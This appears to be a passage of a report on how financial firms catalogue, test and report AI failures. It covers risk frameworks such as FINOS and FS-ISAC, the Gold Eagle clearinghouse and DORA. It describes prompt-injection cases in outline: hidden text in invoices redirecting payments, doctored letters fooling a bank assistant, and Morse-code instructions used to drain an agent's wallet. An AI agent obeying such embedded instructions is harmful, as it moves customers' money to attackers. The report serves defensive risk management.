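FLARE-AI's design draws on comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and MITRE. Some of the experts tried early versions on real flaws they had found. None of the organisations listed is a bank or an insurer, so nobody tested whether the form suits a firm that must protect customer data. FLARE-AI also doesn't produce reports in the format a regulator requires. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

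### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

AVID's pause on new vulnerabilities reflects a disagreement over which AI problems count as vulnerabilities. Vendors often accept reports of prompt injection but reject reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues tallied how vendors' policies treat each type of problem.

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
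| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small because most vendors have no position. Only 18% of the 264 vendors mentioned AI problems in their policies, and 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. The data end in August 2025, and some vendors have probably updated their policies since then.

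Vendors that exclude some AI problems give several reasons. Google says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing it entirely may be infeasible. Meta excludes behaviour that people can't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excludes problems it can't fix directly. Other vendors regard odd answers as normal for a language model or see no measurable effect on security.

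Some of these objections concern whether to pay for a report more than whether the problem is real. A company that rewarded every new wording of an old jailbreak could spend a lot of money without learning much. Google has a separate channel for abuse risks, which it describes as "often inherent to product features", so a report that earns no security bounty may still reach someone who can use it.

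Researchers who want a broader definition focus on the result of an attack. A customer whose data is stolen suffers the same harm whether the attacker used ordinary language or database code. Longpre and colleagues go further and define flaws broadly enough to include jailbreaks. They point out that one jailbreak may work on many companies' models, so a company that dismisses a report may leave others uninformed.

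Bieringer and colleagues partly support the vendors. They argue that almost every model has known types of weakness, so another record showing that a model can fail adds little, and that databases should focus on the weaknesses that attackers exploit. This would make the records more useful to a bank deciding what to fix first. But it would also exclude a new attack method until it had harmed someone, and the victim might never report the loss.

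One policy that Piao and colleagues quote is a workable compromise. It accepts certain AI problems only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. The invoice attack would qualify because it changes a supplier's bank details. Tricking a bank's chatbot into explaining how to disguise a payment would not qualify, even though the answer may break the bank's own rules. A bank that adopted this test would need to record such failures elsewhere.

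## The financial sector's own risk catalogues and how a bank uses them

The financial sector has written its own AI risk catalogues, which list kinds of risk and the controls against them. They don't record what went wrong at particular firms, so a bank can't file a failure in them. To find individual cases, a bank has to search general databases such as AVID and ATLAS, where finance is one industry among many. The sector's catalogues are more useful earlier, when a bank is about to launch an AI system and wants to know what could go wrong.

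### The FINOS framework

FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) is a free online catalogue of risks from generative AI, including language models and the agents built on them. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, is a nonprofit whose members include banks and technology companies. Technologists at Citi, Morgan Stanley and the London Stock Exchange helped write an early version that covered 14 threats, according to American Banker's *Banker-led group shares advice on gen AI's hallucinations, other risks*. In *FINOS AI Governance Framework v2.0*, Borella (2025) announced new guidance on agents. Version 3 is dated 26 October 2026.

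Version 3 has 24 risks, of which 11 are operational, 10 concern security and 3 concern regulation. Risk numbers start with RI and mitigation numbers with MI, so prompt injection is RI-10 and filtering a model's inputs and outputs is MI-03. The risk numbers go up to 30, but six of them have no entry. One mitigation still refers to a missing entry, RI-11.

FINOS links its entries to outside laws and standards, including the EU AI Act, NIST's AI guidance, OWASP's lists of security risks and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A bank can then test a control once and use the result for several audits. For instance, MI-21 describes four levels of record-keeping for agents, from almost no records to a complete log that reveals tampering. According to FINOS, the highest level meets the AI Act's record-keeping rule for high-risk systems and the two lowest don't, but it doesn't say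 whether the second-highest does.

A bank should check the FINOS catalogue's references to outside rules and risk lists before relying on them. FINOS gives fraud detection as an example of a high-risk use under the AI Act, but the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The meaning of a code can also change between editions of a list. OWASP's code LLM03 meant supply-chain flaws in its 2025 list and excessive agency (giving an AI system more power than it needs) in its 2026 list, and FINOS's entries cite both editions.

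Seven entries, RI-24 to RI-30, deal with agents. Some closely match attacks described earlier. RI-25 includes attackers redirecting payments by changing the recipient's details, as in the invoice attack, and RI-27 covers false instructions that stay in an agent's memory. RI-26 covers compromised servers that supply agents with data and tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. RI-30 covers plug-ins for coding agents, whose scripts run with all the permissions of the employee who installed them. FINOS warns that an MCP server running on an employee's computer has most of the same weaknesses as these plug-ins, so controls designed for remote servers may not protect it.

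The framework covers only generative AI, so none of its 24 risks is about video injection or evasion attacks on credit or fraud models. A bank that used only this catalogue would find many risks that apply to its chatbot but very few that apply to the model that approves its loans.

### One entry from description to control

FINOS's entry on prompt injection, RI-10, covers both direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, and indirect injection. FINOS calls direct injection "jailbreaking", so a bank that follows the catalogue may count jailbreaks and prompt injections together.

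The entry's only real case comes from outside finance. A chatbot run by the parcel company DPD swore at a customer who prompted it in unexpected ways. FINOS also cites this case under RI-05, which covers changes between model versions, using a headline that blames a DPD error. The right fix depends on the cause, since filtering messages might stop a manipulative customer, but a faulty update calls for better testing before release.

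All the banking examples are hypothetical. In one, an attacker gets an advice chatbot to reveal the bank's investment algorithms. In another, hidden text in a market report changes the summary an analyst reads. Both are plausible, but a bank can't use them to estimate how often such attacks happen or what they cost. The Morse code theft from Grok's wallet in May 2026 would be a better example because money actually moved.

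In MI-03, which applies to this risk, FINOS recommends filtering internal documents before they go to an outside service, as well as users' messages and the model's replies. Keyword filters catch simple attacks, and a second language model can look for subtler ones. FINOS warns against relying on the model's own instructions, since attackers can often get around them. It also notes that when replies appear word by word, a customer may see confidential data before the filter has read enough to stop the reply, but waiting for the whole reply makes the chatbot feel slow.

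FINOS describes what kinds of filter to build but gives no detection rates for these methods, so the bank has to decide for itself how well its filters must work.

### Catalogues from FS-ISAC, the US Treasury and Singapore

FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) is an earlier catalogue from the organisation through which financial firms share warnings about cyber threats. It builds on NIST's vocabulary and adds problems that matter to firms using chatbots, such as hallucinations. Its section on prompt injection is unusually detailed, with separate entries for role-play, foreign languages, coded text and many other techniques. Unlike FINOS, it uses "jailbreak" only for an attack that keeps the model's safeguards off for later messages.

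The FS-ISAC framework is now mainly of historical interest. It came out in February 2024, before agents were common, and lists their excessive permissions as one threat among many. FINOS, by contrast, now has seven entries on agents. FS-ISAC published five related papers, including a guide to evaluating AI vendors.

The US Treasury's resources come from a partnership between regulators and the industry. More than 100 financial institutions took part in developing its risk framework, according to Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which dates the release to 19 February 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced the framework and a lexicon as part of a larger series. Grant Thornton, a consultancy, describes six resources in all:

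- The AI Lexicon defines terms that have a specific meaning in finance.
- The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) helps firms assess their AI risks and choose controls.
- Two papers on identity and authentication cover deepfake impersonation, synthetic identities and AI agents that carry out attacks.
- A paper on explainability collects good practice for explaining what AI systems do.
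- A "data nutrition label" gives firms a standard way to evaluate the data behind an AI system.
- A paper on AI-enhanced fraud covers education, incident response and reporting.

The FS AI RMF is the closest of these to a catalogue. It has 230 control objectives, each stating a result the firm's controls should achieve. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* explains that they follow the four functions of NIST's general AI framework (govern, map, measure and manage). A questionnaire determines a firm's stage of AI adoption, and the objectives are grouped by stage so that firms can scale their efforts, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. A small bank trying out its first chatbot therefore doesn't have to start with all 230.

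Part of the framework's regulatory background has changed since its release. KPMG's *Deconstructing Cyber Risk Institute* lists SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk, among the framework's sources. In April 2026, two months after the framework came out, US banking regulators excluded generative AI and agents from that guidance, according to FINOS. British guidance still covers both. A bank that runs the same chatbot in London and New York therefore has to apply model-risk rules to it only in London, although US consumer and lending laws still apply in New York.

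Singapore has a comparable catalogue from MindForge, a consortium that works on generative AI in finance. *MindForge / Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, from LatticeFlow AI, a vendor that links such controls to tests, lists 40 risks and 106 controls in the July 2024 version. The count may reflect how LatticeFlow AI divided up the original. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes further guidance from a consortium associated with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator. This guidance includes a recommendation that firms prepare monitoring and contingency plans before they launch an AI system.

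### Taking a customer-service assistant through the steps

Suppose a bank wants to launch an assistant that answers questions about cards, reads letters customers upload, and can freeze a card. The assistant runs on a model the bank rents from a vendor. FINOS's *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks* suggests eight steps for such a case, from defining what the system does to documenting the decision to launch it.

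The bank first adds the assistant to its list of AI systems. The entry should say that the assistant accepts uploads and can freeze cards, which the description "customer chatbot" would leave out. It should also name the model's version, the vendor, the data and tools the assistant can use, and an employee responsible for it.

The bank then selects the risks that apply. It can leave out RI-30 because the assistant uses no plug-ins. It can also leave out RI-27, on poisoned memory, if the assistant keeps no memory between conversations. The bank should write down that reason, since it would no longer hold if a later update added memory.

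Each remaining risk needs a control and a test. Matching them takes some judgement. For one outside document's heading on cybersecurity and data protection, FINOS lists eight risks and eight mitigations separately, and the two lists alone don't show which mitigation addresses which risk. The bank's own table might include these four rows, with invented results:

| Risk | What could go wrong | Control | Test and result |
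|---|---|---|---|
| RI-10, prompt injection | Hidden text in a scam letter makes the assistant call the letter genuine | MI-03, filtering | 300 doctored letters: 9 fooled the assistant. 1,000 ordinary letters: the filter blocked 40 |
| RI-24, actions without authority | The assistant freezes another customer's card | MI-18, least privilege: the card system accepts requests only for the logged-in customer | 200 forged requests: the card system refused them all |
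| RI-05, model versions | The vendor changes the model, so the old test results no longer apply | MI-10, staying on a fixed version | Contract review: the vendor guarantees each version for only 60 days |
| RI-01, data leaked to the vendor | The vendor keeps customers' messages | MI-07, contract terms | Contract review: the vendor keeps messages for 30 days and won't say who can read them |

The assistant resisted 97% of the doctored letters. FINOS's guidance on acceptance testing allows language models to fail some tests but sets no threshold. A 3% error rate might be tolerable for questions about card fees, where the mistakes are accidental. But a scammer could find one of the nine letters that worked and send it to thousands of customers.

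The filter also blocked 4% of ordinary letters. If customers upload 2,000 letters a day, employees would have to handle about 80 that the filter had blocked by mistake.

For the card test, the testers bypassed the model and sent forged requests straight to the card system. This checks whether the control works even if an attacker has completely fooled the model, so the result should still hold when the vendor changes the model. The result for doctored letters may not hold, so the bank should repeat that test before every update.

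The bank records the letters and both contract problems as gaps, each with a responsible person and a deadline. The simplest way to close the first gap is to launch without uploads. If the bank accepts the risk instead, a named manager should sign the decision. The catalogues don't set an acceptable level of risk, and FS-ISAC explicitly leaves that to each firm.

FINOS's guidance on contracts and model versions also contains many of the questions the bank should ask its vendor, such as whether the vendor keeps customers' messages or trains models on them, how much notice it gives before changing the model, and whether the bank can test the new version first. If the vendor says it tests for prompt injection, the bank also needs to know which version it tested, how many attacks it tried and how many succeeded. Many banks may struggle to judge the answers, since few firms in the British survey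 relied on deep technical understanding of the AI they had bought.

FINOS's advice on what to log is less consistent. At the second-highest level of MI-21, an agent writes down its reasoning before it uses a tool. FINOS's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, instead recommends logging decisions and actions, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what it actually did. The second approach makes more sense for the assistant. If a customer disputes a frozen card, the bank needs a record of the login, the customer's message, the command sent to the card system and the response, because the assistant's explanation could be wrong.

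### Do the catalogues change anything?

A bank could fill in this table without making the assistant much safer. It could mark MI-03 as done with almost any filter, yet all the guardrails that Yang and colleagues tested on financial agents missed many attacks. A longer catalogue doesn't solve this. *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025) reports 33,827 words on 34 risks and mitigations, but a bank could copy all of them into its files without running a test.

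Listing an attack in a catalogue also doesn't prevent it. FS-ISAC listed Morse code as a way to disguise instructions more than two years before the theft from Grok's wallet. Bankr, the service that sent the money, may never have seen the list, so the theft is weak evidence about whether catalogues protect the firms that use them.

The evidence of benefits is also weak. FINOS argues that when every firm writes its own controls, firms duplicate costs and can't compare their results. This is plausible, but its submission gives no figures. The submission does cite an article about Morgan Stanley to claim that banks can approve new software much faster, but it credits this to CALM, a separate tool for describing software designs, rather than the risk catalogue. The Canadian bank BMO (2025) announced that it had joined FINOS's work on shared AI controls, which shows interest but not results.

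Grant Thornton's 2026 survey found that only 18% of banking leaders were fully confident of passing an independent review of their AI controls within 90 days. This suggests that many banks need to do more work on their controls, though Grant Thornton sells help with that. The question measured leaders' confidence, not whether the controls stopped attacks or whether a risk catalogue had improved them.

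A bank could measure the table's effect by counting the launches it delayed, the permissions it removed and the vendors it rejected because of the table. It could also use software to enforce the table. FINOS promotes controls that software can read and has built a demonstration for loan approvals. A similar system could block the assistant's launch until the assistant had passed the required tests, though someone would still have to choose good tests and set the thresholds.

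The best argument for catalogues is that they can prompt useful questions before a system launches. If the furniture maker had worked through RI-24 before launching its invoice agent, someone might have asked why the agent could edit supplier records, which the attack depended on.

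## Why financial firms share few AI failures, and schemes to change that

Most of the banking examples in the sector's catalogues are hypothetical because banks rarely publish real ones. Reporting an AI failure mostly benefits a bank's competitors, while nearly all the harm falls on the bank itself.

Suppose ten banks use the same invoice-paying agent, and one of them discovers that hidden text can redirect a payment. It fixes its own settings. Warning the other nine banks would save them $100,000 each on average, or $900,000 in all. But the first bank thinks there is a 2% chance that the warning will lead to a lawsuit or penalty costing it $10 million, which is an expected cost of $200,000. The warning would leave the ten banks $700,000 better off overall, but the first bank keeps quiet because it would expect to lose $200,000.

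All ten banks would be better off if each warned the others whenever it found a flaw. Even then, each would do best to read the others' warnings and keep its own findings to itself.

A customer who lost money could cite the report as evidence that the bank knew about the flaw. A supervisor could ask why the agent had permission to change payment details, then look into the bank's other AI systems. With ordinary software a bank can often blame the vendor, but an AI failure may also involve the bank's own settings or training data, which makes it more embarrassing. The bank benefits if the vendor produces a better fix or other banks share their own failures in return, but those gains are uncertain and come later.

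Voluntary schemes are meant to reduce the harm a bank expects from reporting an AI failure, either by hiding the bank's name or by limiting what regulators and courts can do with its report. Compulsory schemes penalise banks that don't report.

### What companies tell investors

HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* found no explicit reference to an AI incident in SEC filings, even though mentions of AI risk were increasing. The finding is hard to assess because HCLTech's public summary doesn't include the study's authors, the number of filings or the search method. A search for "AI incident", for example, would miss a filing in which a bank described such an incident as a fraud loss or a model error.

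The finding is also weak evidence of how often AI fails, because filings would contain few AI incidents even if such incidents were common. Listed US companies have to report a cyber incident promptly only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For a bank that earns $10 billion a year, a $5 million theft through a hijacked agent is 0.05% of profit and probably isn't material. Two Sigma is privately owned and doesn't publish annual reports for shareholders.

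HCLTech proposes five types of incident: operational failures, decision-support errors, trading anomalies, fraud and misuse, and compliance and privacy failures. These types overlap, since the alleged tampering at Two Sigma would count as both a trading anomaly and fraud, and the invoice attack as both fraud and an operational failure. The taxonomy also covers causes and impacts, which could help separate attacks from accidents if firms filled in those details. HCLTech sells technology services, including AI, and benefits if financial firms decide they need help with AI risk.

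### Sharing in confidence

FS-ISAC runs private channels where member firms exchange warnings. The sender can use a convention called the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely recipients may share a warning.

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in the meeting or conversation |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
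| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, such as other financial firms, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends TLP:CLEAR only for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse. A working example of the hidden invoice text wouldn't qualify. If the bank marks it TLP:AMBER, another bank can warn business customers who use similar agents, but it can't tell the agent's developer without permission unless the developer is a client. The marking may therefore keep the warning from the company best placed to fix the flaw. The marking also has no legal force, so a court could still order a bank to hand over the message.

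Members can also submit warnings anonymously, but the details may still identify them. If only two banks in a country use a particular voice-recognition product, readers will know that a report of criminals fooling it came from one of them. The date and the amount stolen may reveal which one. The bank can replace "$3.2 million on 12 May" with "a seven-figure sum this spring" and the warning will be almost as useful. Removing the product's name would protect the bank more, but the product's other customers need that detail most.

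FS-ISAC has asked its members to share more intelligence on AI-enabled attack techniques, what models can do and how attackers are using them. The request is the last of 12 recommendations in its *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, updated in 2026, which also encourages firms to work with suppliers on fixes before anyone discloses a vulnerability. The request mainly concerns attacks that criminals carry out with AI, not failures of the members' own AI. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell how many of those failures members report.

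In October 2024, MITRE, the nonprofit behind ATLAS, started a scheme specifically for AI incidents. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE considers contributors for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports. This gives firms a reason to contribute, because a bank that reports nothing may not see others' reports. The partners in the wider project included Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered and FS-ISAC.

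Partnership doesn't mean that any of these banks has submitted a failure of its own. There also appears to be no public figure for how many incidents firms have submitted in confidence, or how many of those came from finance. A bank deciding whether to join therefore has little evidence of what it would receive.

### What Gold Eagle collects

The US government has a larger scheme for sharing vulnerabilities, but it mostly concerns a different problem. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury was to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA, and to work with willing AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. On 14 July the White House (2026) announced the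 clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, and said it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities.

The "AI" in the order's phrase refers mainly to how people find the bugs. Recent models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, can find bugs much faster than human researchers, and the companies that maintain the software struggle to keep up with the reports. Gold Eagle is supposed to check which reports are real, remove duplicates and decide what to fix first. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that validated findings then go to software vendors, system operators and government agencies. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

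Published accounts differ on how reports enter Gold Eagle. In National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the law firm K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's system for coordinating disclosure. The law firm Steptoe says reports enter through VINCE first. CISA's account, as reported by ExecutiveGov, is closer to K&L Gates's because it calls Gold Eagle an additional reporting channel. The order matters to a bank because it determines who sees the report first.

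It is also unclear whether flaws in AI models are in scope. The order directs the clearinghouse to deal with "software vulnerabilities", which would clearly include an ordinary coding error in the invoice agent, but it doesn't mention flaws in models. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency's own disclosure programme uses a broader legal definition that covers any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

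A face-matching system that accepts injected video arguably fits that definition, because an identity check is a security control. The hidden invoice text might also fit if it bypasses payment approval. A credit model that borrowers can game probably doesn't, since it predicts repayment and doesn't control access to anything. Even if Gold Eagle accepted all these reports, its main purpose is to get patches written and distributed, and some AI flaws have no patch.

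### The case for Gold Eagle and the doubts

The government's main argument for a central clearinghouse is that companies and agencies waste effort by scanning for the same bugs and working on the same fixes. A clearinghouse could also identify bugs that threaten several industries. Putting the Treasury in charge makes some sense, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

Security experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch were sceptical. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, thought checking reports and removing duplicates would be valuable if the government did it well. But she said the CERT Coordination Center didn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also said researchers and vendors had built trust with the center over decades and had working relationships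 with CISA, but not with the Treasury. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead.

Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was probably out of date because organisations had become better at filtering them. He saw more value in the government telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. These critics have their own interests, since Chainguard runs a competing coordination project and Luta advises organisations on handling vulnerability reports. But their most practical objection, the shortage of analysts, would be easy to test if the government published how many reports arrive each month and how long each takes to reach a vendor.

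Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched bugs would attract hackers. In late November 2026 the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, took some systems offline after an unauthorised user got in, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. This is only indirect evidence about the safety of Gold Eagle's reports, because VINCE runs at Carnegie Mellon University, not the Treasury.

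### What a bank risks by submitting a report

In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), cybersecurity lawyer Avi Gesser warns that regulators or plaintiffs could use what a bank submits against it, including how long it had known about a flaw. Gesser had seen no assurance of confidentiality like the one in Project Fortress, an earlier Treasury cybersecurity programme for financial firms. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, similarly said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that unclear protections could make companies hesitate to report.

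The main legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the Act limits liability for sharing information about cyber threats and defences. It also offers protection from antitrust law and regulatory enforcement, and sets confidentiality rules. However, companies may be unsure whether the Act covers everything they do through Gold Eagle, and Wiley Rein suggests that contracts or government policies could fill the gaps.

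Gesser's example may be one of those gaps. The Act protects information needed to describe or identify a threat, which covers a description of the bug but may not cover an email showing that the bank had ignored it for six months. A bank can reduce this risk by submitting only the technical details. It can also use a pseudonym, since CERT/CC's *Reporter FAQ* explains that other participants in a VINCE case see only the reporter's chosen display name. A pseudonym offers little protection, though, if only one bank uses the flawed software. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced a new platform for reports to CISA, compulsory after 17 November 2026, so a bank would need to check whether the same anonymity rules apply there.

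The Act may not last. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations want Congress to keep a provision in the House's defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The December deadline still stood on 23 November, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the Act had already lapsed twice.

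At the launch, a senior government official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the protections were not renewed. A bank's lawyers have good reason to wait, because they can't be sure the protections will still be in force when the bank submits its next report.

Banks may still feel pressure to join Gold Eagle, even though it is formally voluntary. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that banking supervisors could come to see participation, or at least attention to the scheme's findings, as part of sound risk management. A bank that stayed out might then have to explain why.

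### Compulsory reporting

Financial firms in the EU already have to report serious technology failures. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to notify their supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They must send an update within 72 hours of that first notice and a final report about a month later.

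To count as major, an incident must generally affect a critical service and meet further thresholds, which include losses above €100,000 and effects in at least two EU countries. A single €18,000 invoice fraud would probably not qualify. However, repeated incidents with the same apparent cause can count together if they happen within six months, so a series of payments redirected by the same hidden text might qualify. The firm must first recognise the common cause, which is difficult if it records each payment as ordinary fraud.

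DORA covers incidents that compromise the security of a firm's systems. A borrower who games a credit model hasn't necessarily done that, since the software may have worked as designed.

The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. High-risk systems include models that score people's creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud. A bank that builds its own credit model counts as the developer. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, so banks will have little to report under the Act before then.

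The duty will also be narrow for banks. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. DORA will probably put banks in this group. A bank would then have to report a credit model that discriminates by ethnic origin, but probably not one that fraudsters had tricked into lending them millions.

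In August 2025, a committee appointed by India's central bank recommended a broader scheme, in which financial regulators would create a reporting system specifically for AI incidents, covering both regulated firms and fintech companies. Regulators would be lenient with firms that reported promptly and in good faith. The recommendation was not binding, and the scheme's effect would depend largely on how regulators defined an incident.

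On a plain reading, the three would treat the same events quite differently:

| Event at a bank | DORA | AI Act, from December 2027 | Indian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an agent send €5 million of customers' money abroad, affecting two EU countries | Very likely | Probably not, since payment agents aren't listed as high-risk | Yes |
| A borrower gets one loan by gaming the credit model | No | No | Probably, if the bank notices |
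| The credit model discriminates by ethnic origin | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Testers find a flaw before anyone exploits it | No | No | Unclear |

None of these duties guarantees that other banks hear about a failure. DORA reports go to supervisors, and the EU's financial authorities publish only anonymised totals each year. The totals might show that attacks on payment systems are increasing, but they wouldn't include the hidden sentence that another bank needs to test its own agent. DORA allows firms to share threat information with each other but doesn't require it.

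The Indian committee's promise of tolerance addresses the bank's incentives more directly. In the example of the ten banks, suppose the promise lowered the chance of a $10 million penalty or lawsuit from 2% to 0.5%. The expected cost of reporting would fall from $200,000 to $50,000, which is still more than the bank gains. A small fine for concealment could make up the difference, but only if the regulator had a realistic chance of discovering it. The regulator also can't promise that customers won't sue, so a bank facing large claims might keep quiet anyway.

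## Recurring weaknesses across the records

Financial firms share few of their AI failures, so anyone looking for patterns has to start with the public databases, which contain few financial cases. Five of the cases described earlier have entries in ATLAS, AIID or AVID. ATLAS and AVID both include the fraud at the Shanghai tax office. ATLAS also includes iProov's live face swap, which the company's red team (staff who attack systems with permission) carried out in a test environment, according to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025). ATLAS and AIID both cover ProKYC, a tool that criminals can buy to defeat identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. AIID includes the thefts from AIXBT and Grok's wallet.

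| Grouped by | Group | Cases | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System attacked | Identity check | 3 (Shanghai, iProov, ProKYC) | 5 |
| | Agent | 2 (AIXBT, Grok's wallet) | 2 |
| Entry point | Camera feed or uploaded document | 3 (Shanghai, iProov, ProKYC) | 5 |
| | Public post | 1 (Grok's wallet) | 1 |
| | Control dashboard | 1 (AIXBT) | 1 |
| Kind of evidence | Laboratory experiment | 0 | 0 |
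| | Red team | 1 (iProov) | 1 |
| | Tool for sale | 1 (ProKYC) | 2 |
| | Loss in the world | 3 (Shanghai, AIXBT, Grok's wallet) | 4 |

These numbers are minimums, and a full search would almost certainly find more financial entries. The table leaves out at least one, on a "flash crash", because Krawczyk and colleagues attribute it to a trading algorithm and don't mention an attacker. Two of the three losses also need caveats, because the Shanghai victim was a tax authority and AIXBT's maintainer denied that anyone had manipulated the agent.

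None of the first 175 titles on AVID's 2026 list names a financial firm or a financial use. Of those reports, 58 cover ordinary software vulnerabilities, 66 cover jailbreaks and prompt injections, and 51 come from running one scanner on one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. Some probably still matter to banks, such as the several that concern PyTorch, a common toolkit for building neural networks.

Published analyses of the databases cover all industries and rely heavily on research papers. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) extracted 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from AIID and 55 from peer-reviewed literature. It describes the ATLAS threats as real-world incidents, but according to EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, ATLAS mixes real attacks with red-team demonstrations. Fewer than 38 of the 93 threats may therefore come from attacks by criminals.

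Krawczyk and colleagues also list the sectors that AI incidents affect most, using a classification from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The list includes transportation, law enforcement and retail, but not finance. Banks may have fewer incidents than retailers, or they may be better at keeping them private.

### Testing five patterns

The attacks and experiments described earlier suggest five weaknesses that might recur:

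- A firm accepts an input as true because it arrives through a normal channel.
- A firm treats a score as if it were the thing the score measures.
- A system or employee has wider permissions than the task needs.
- A model retrains on outcomes that an attacker can influence.
- Many firms depend on the same supplier or model.

The table compares these with six cases from outside the laboratory. The Two Sigma case rests on allegations, and the Norwegian one involved a pricing program with fixed rules.

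| Case | Trusted channel | Score taken for the real thing | Excess permissions | Retraining | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| Hong Kong loans and accounts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| Norwegian day traders | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Two Sigma | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Grok's wallet | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
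| AIXBT | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The trusted-channel pattern fits the most cases but is the least informative, because almost any attack on a model has to arrive through some input. Zeng and colleagues similarly note that attackers in finance often use legitimate channels. The pattern becomes useful if it leads to a check the firm could have made. The tax office could have tested whether its video came from a real camera, and Bankr could have asked the wallet's owner to confirm the transfer. But the Norwegian traders' orders were real, so checking their authenticity wouldn't have helped Timber Hill. Two Sigma doesn't fit the pattern because the employee allegedly changed the models directly.

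The second pattern also needs a stricter test, because every score is an imperfect measure. A score is dangerous if someone can easily change it without changing what it is supposed to measure. A face match passes as proof of identity even when the face is synthetic. Timber Hill's program treated a purchase of ten shares as the same sign of demand as a purchase of thousands. The borrower who pays down a credit card for only ten days exploits a credit score in the same way.

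No case in the table involves both a misleading score and excess permissions. The identity checks and the pricing program made judgements that attackers could distort, whereas AIXBT and Bankr's bot carried out orders they should have refused or limited. A future system could have both weaknesses, such as an insurer's agent that scores a claim and then pays it.

Excess permissions also explain some losses without an attacker, such as Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift and the OpenAI model's use of someone else's wallet. This pattern is more useful than the others for deciding what to fix, because limiting permissions protects against both attacks and accidents. It also has the best-tested remedy, the list of approved payees, which blocked every diverted payment in the shopping-agent tests.

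AVID's list gives some indirect support. At least 13 of its first 58 reports for 2026 have titles about authorisation, access control or privileges. Most of these describe coding errors that let users do things they shouldn't be able to do, which isn't quite the same as giving an agent too much power, and none is identifiably about finance.

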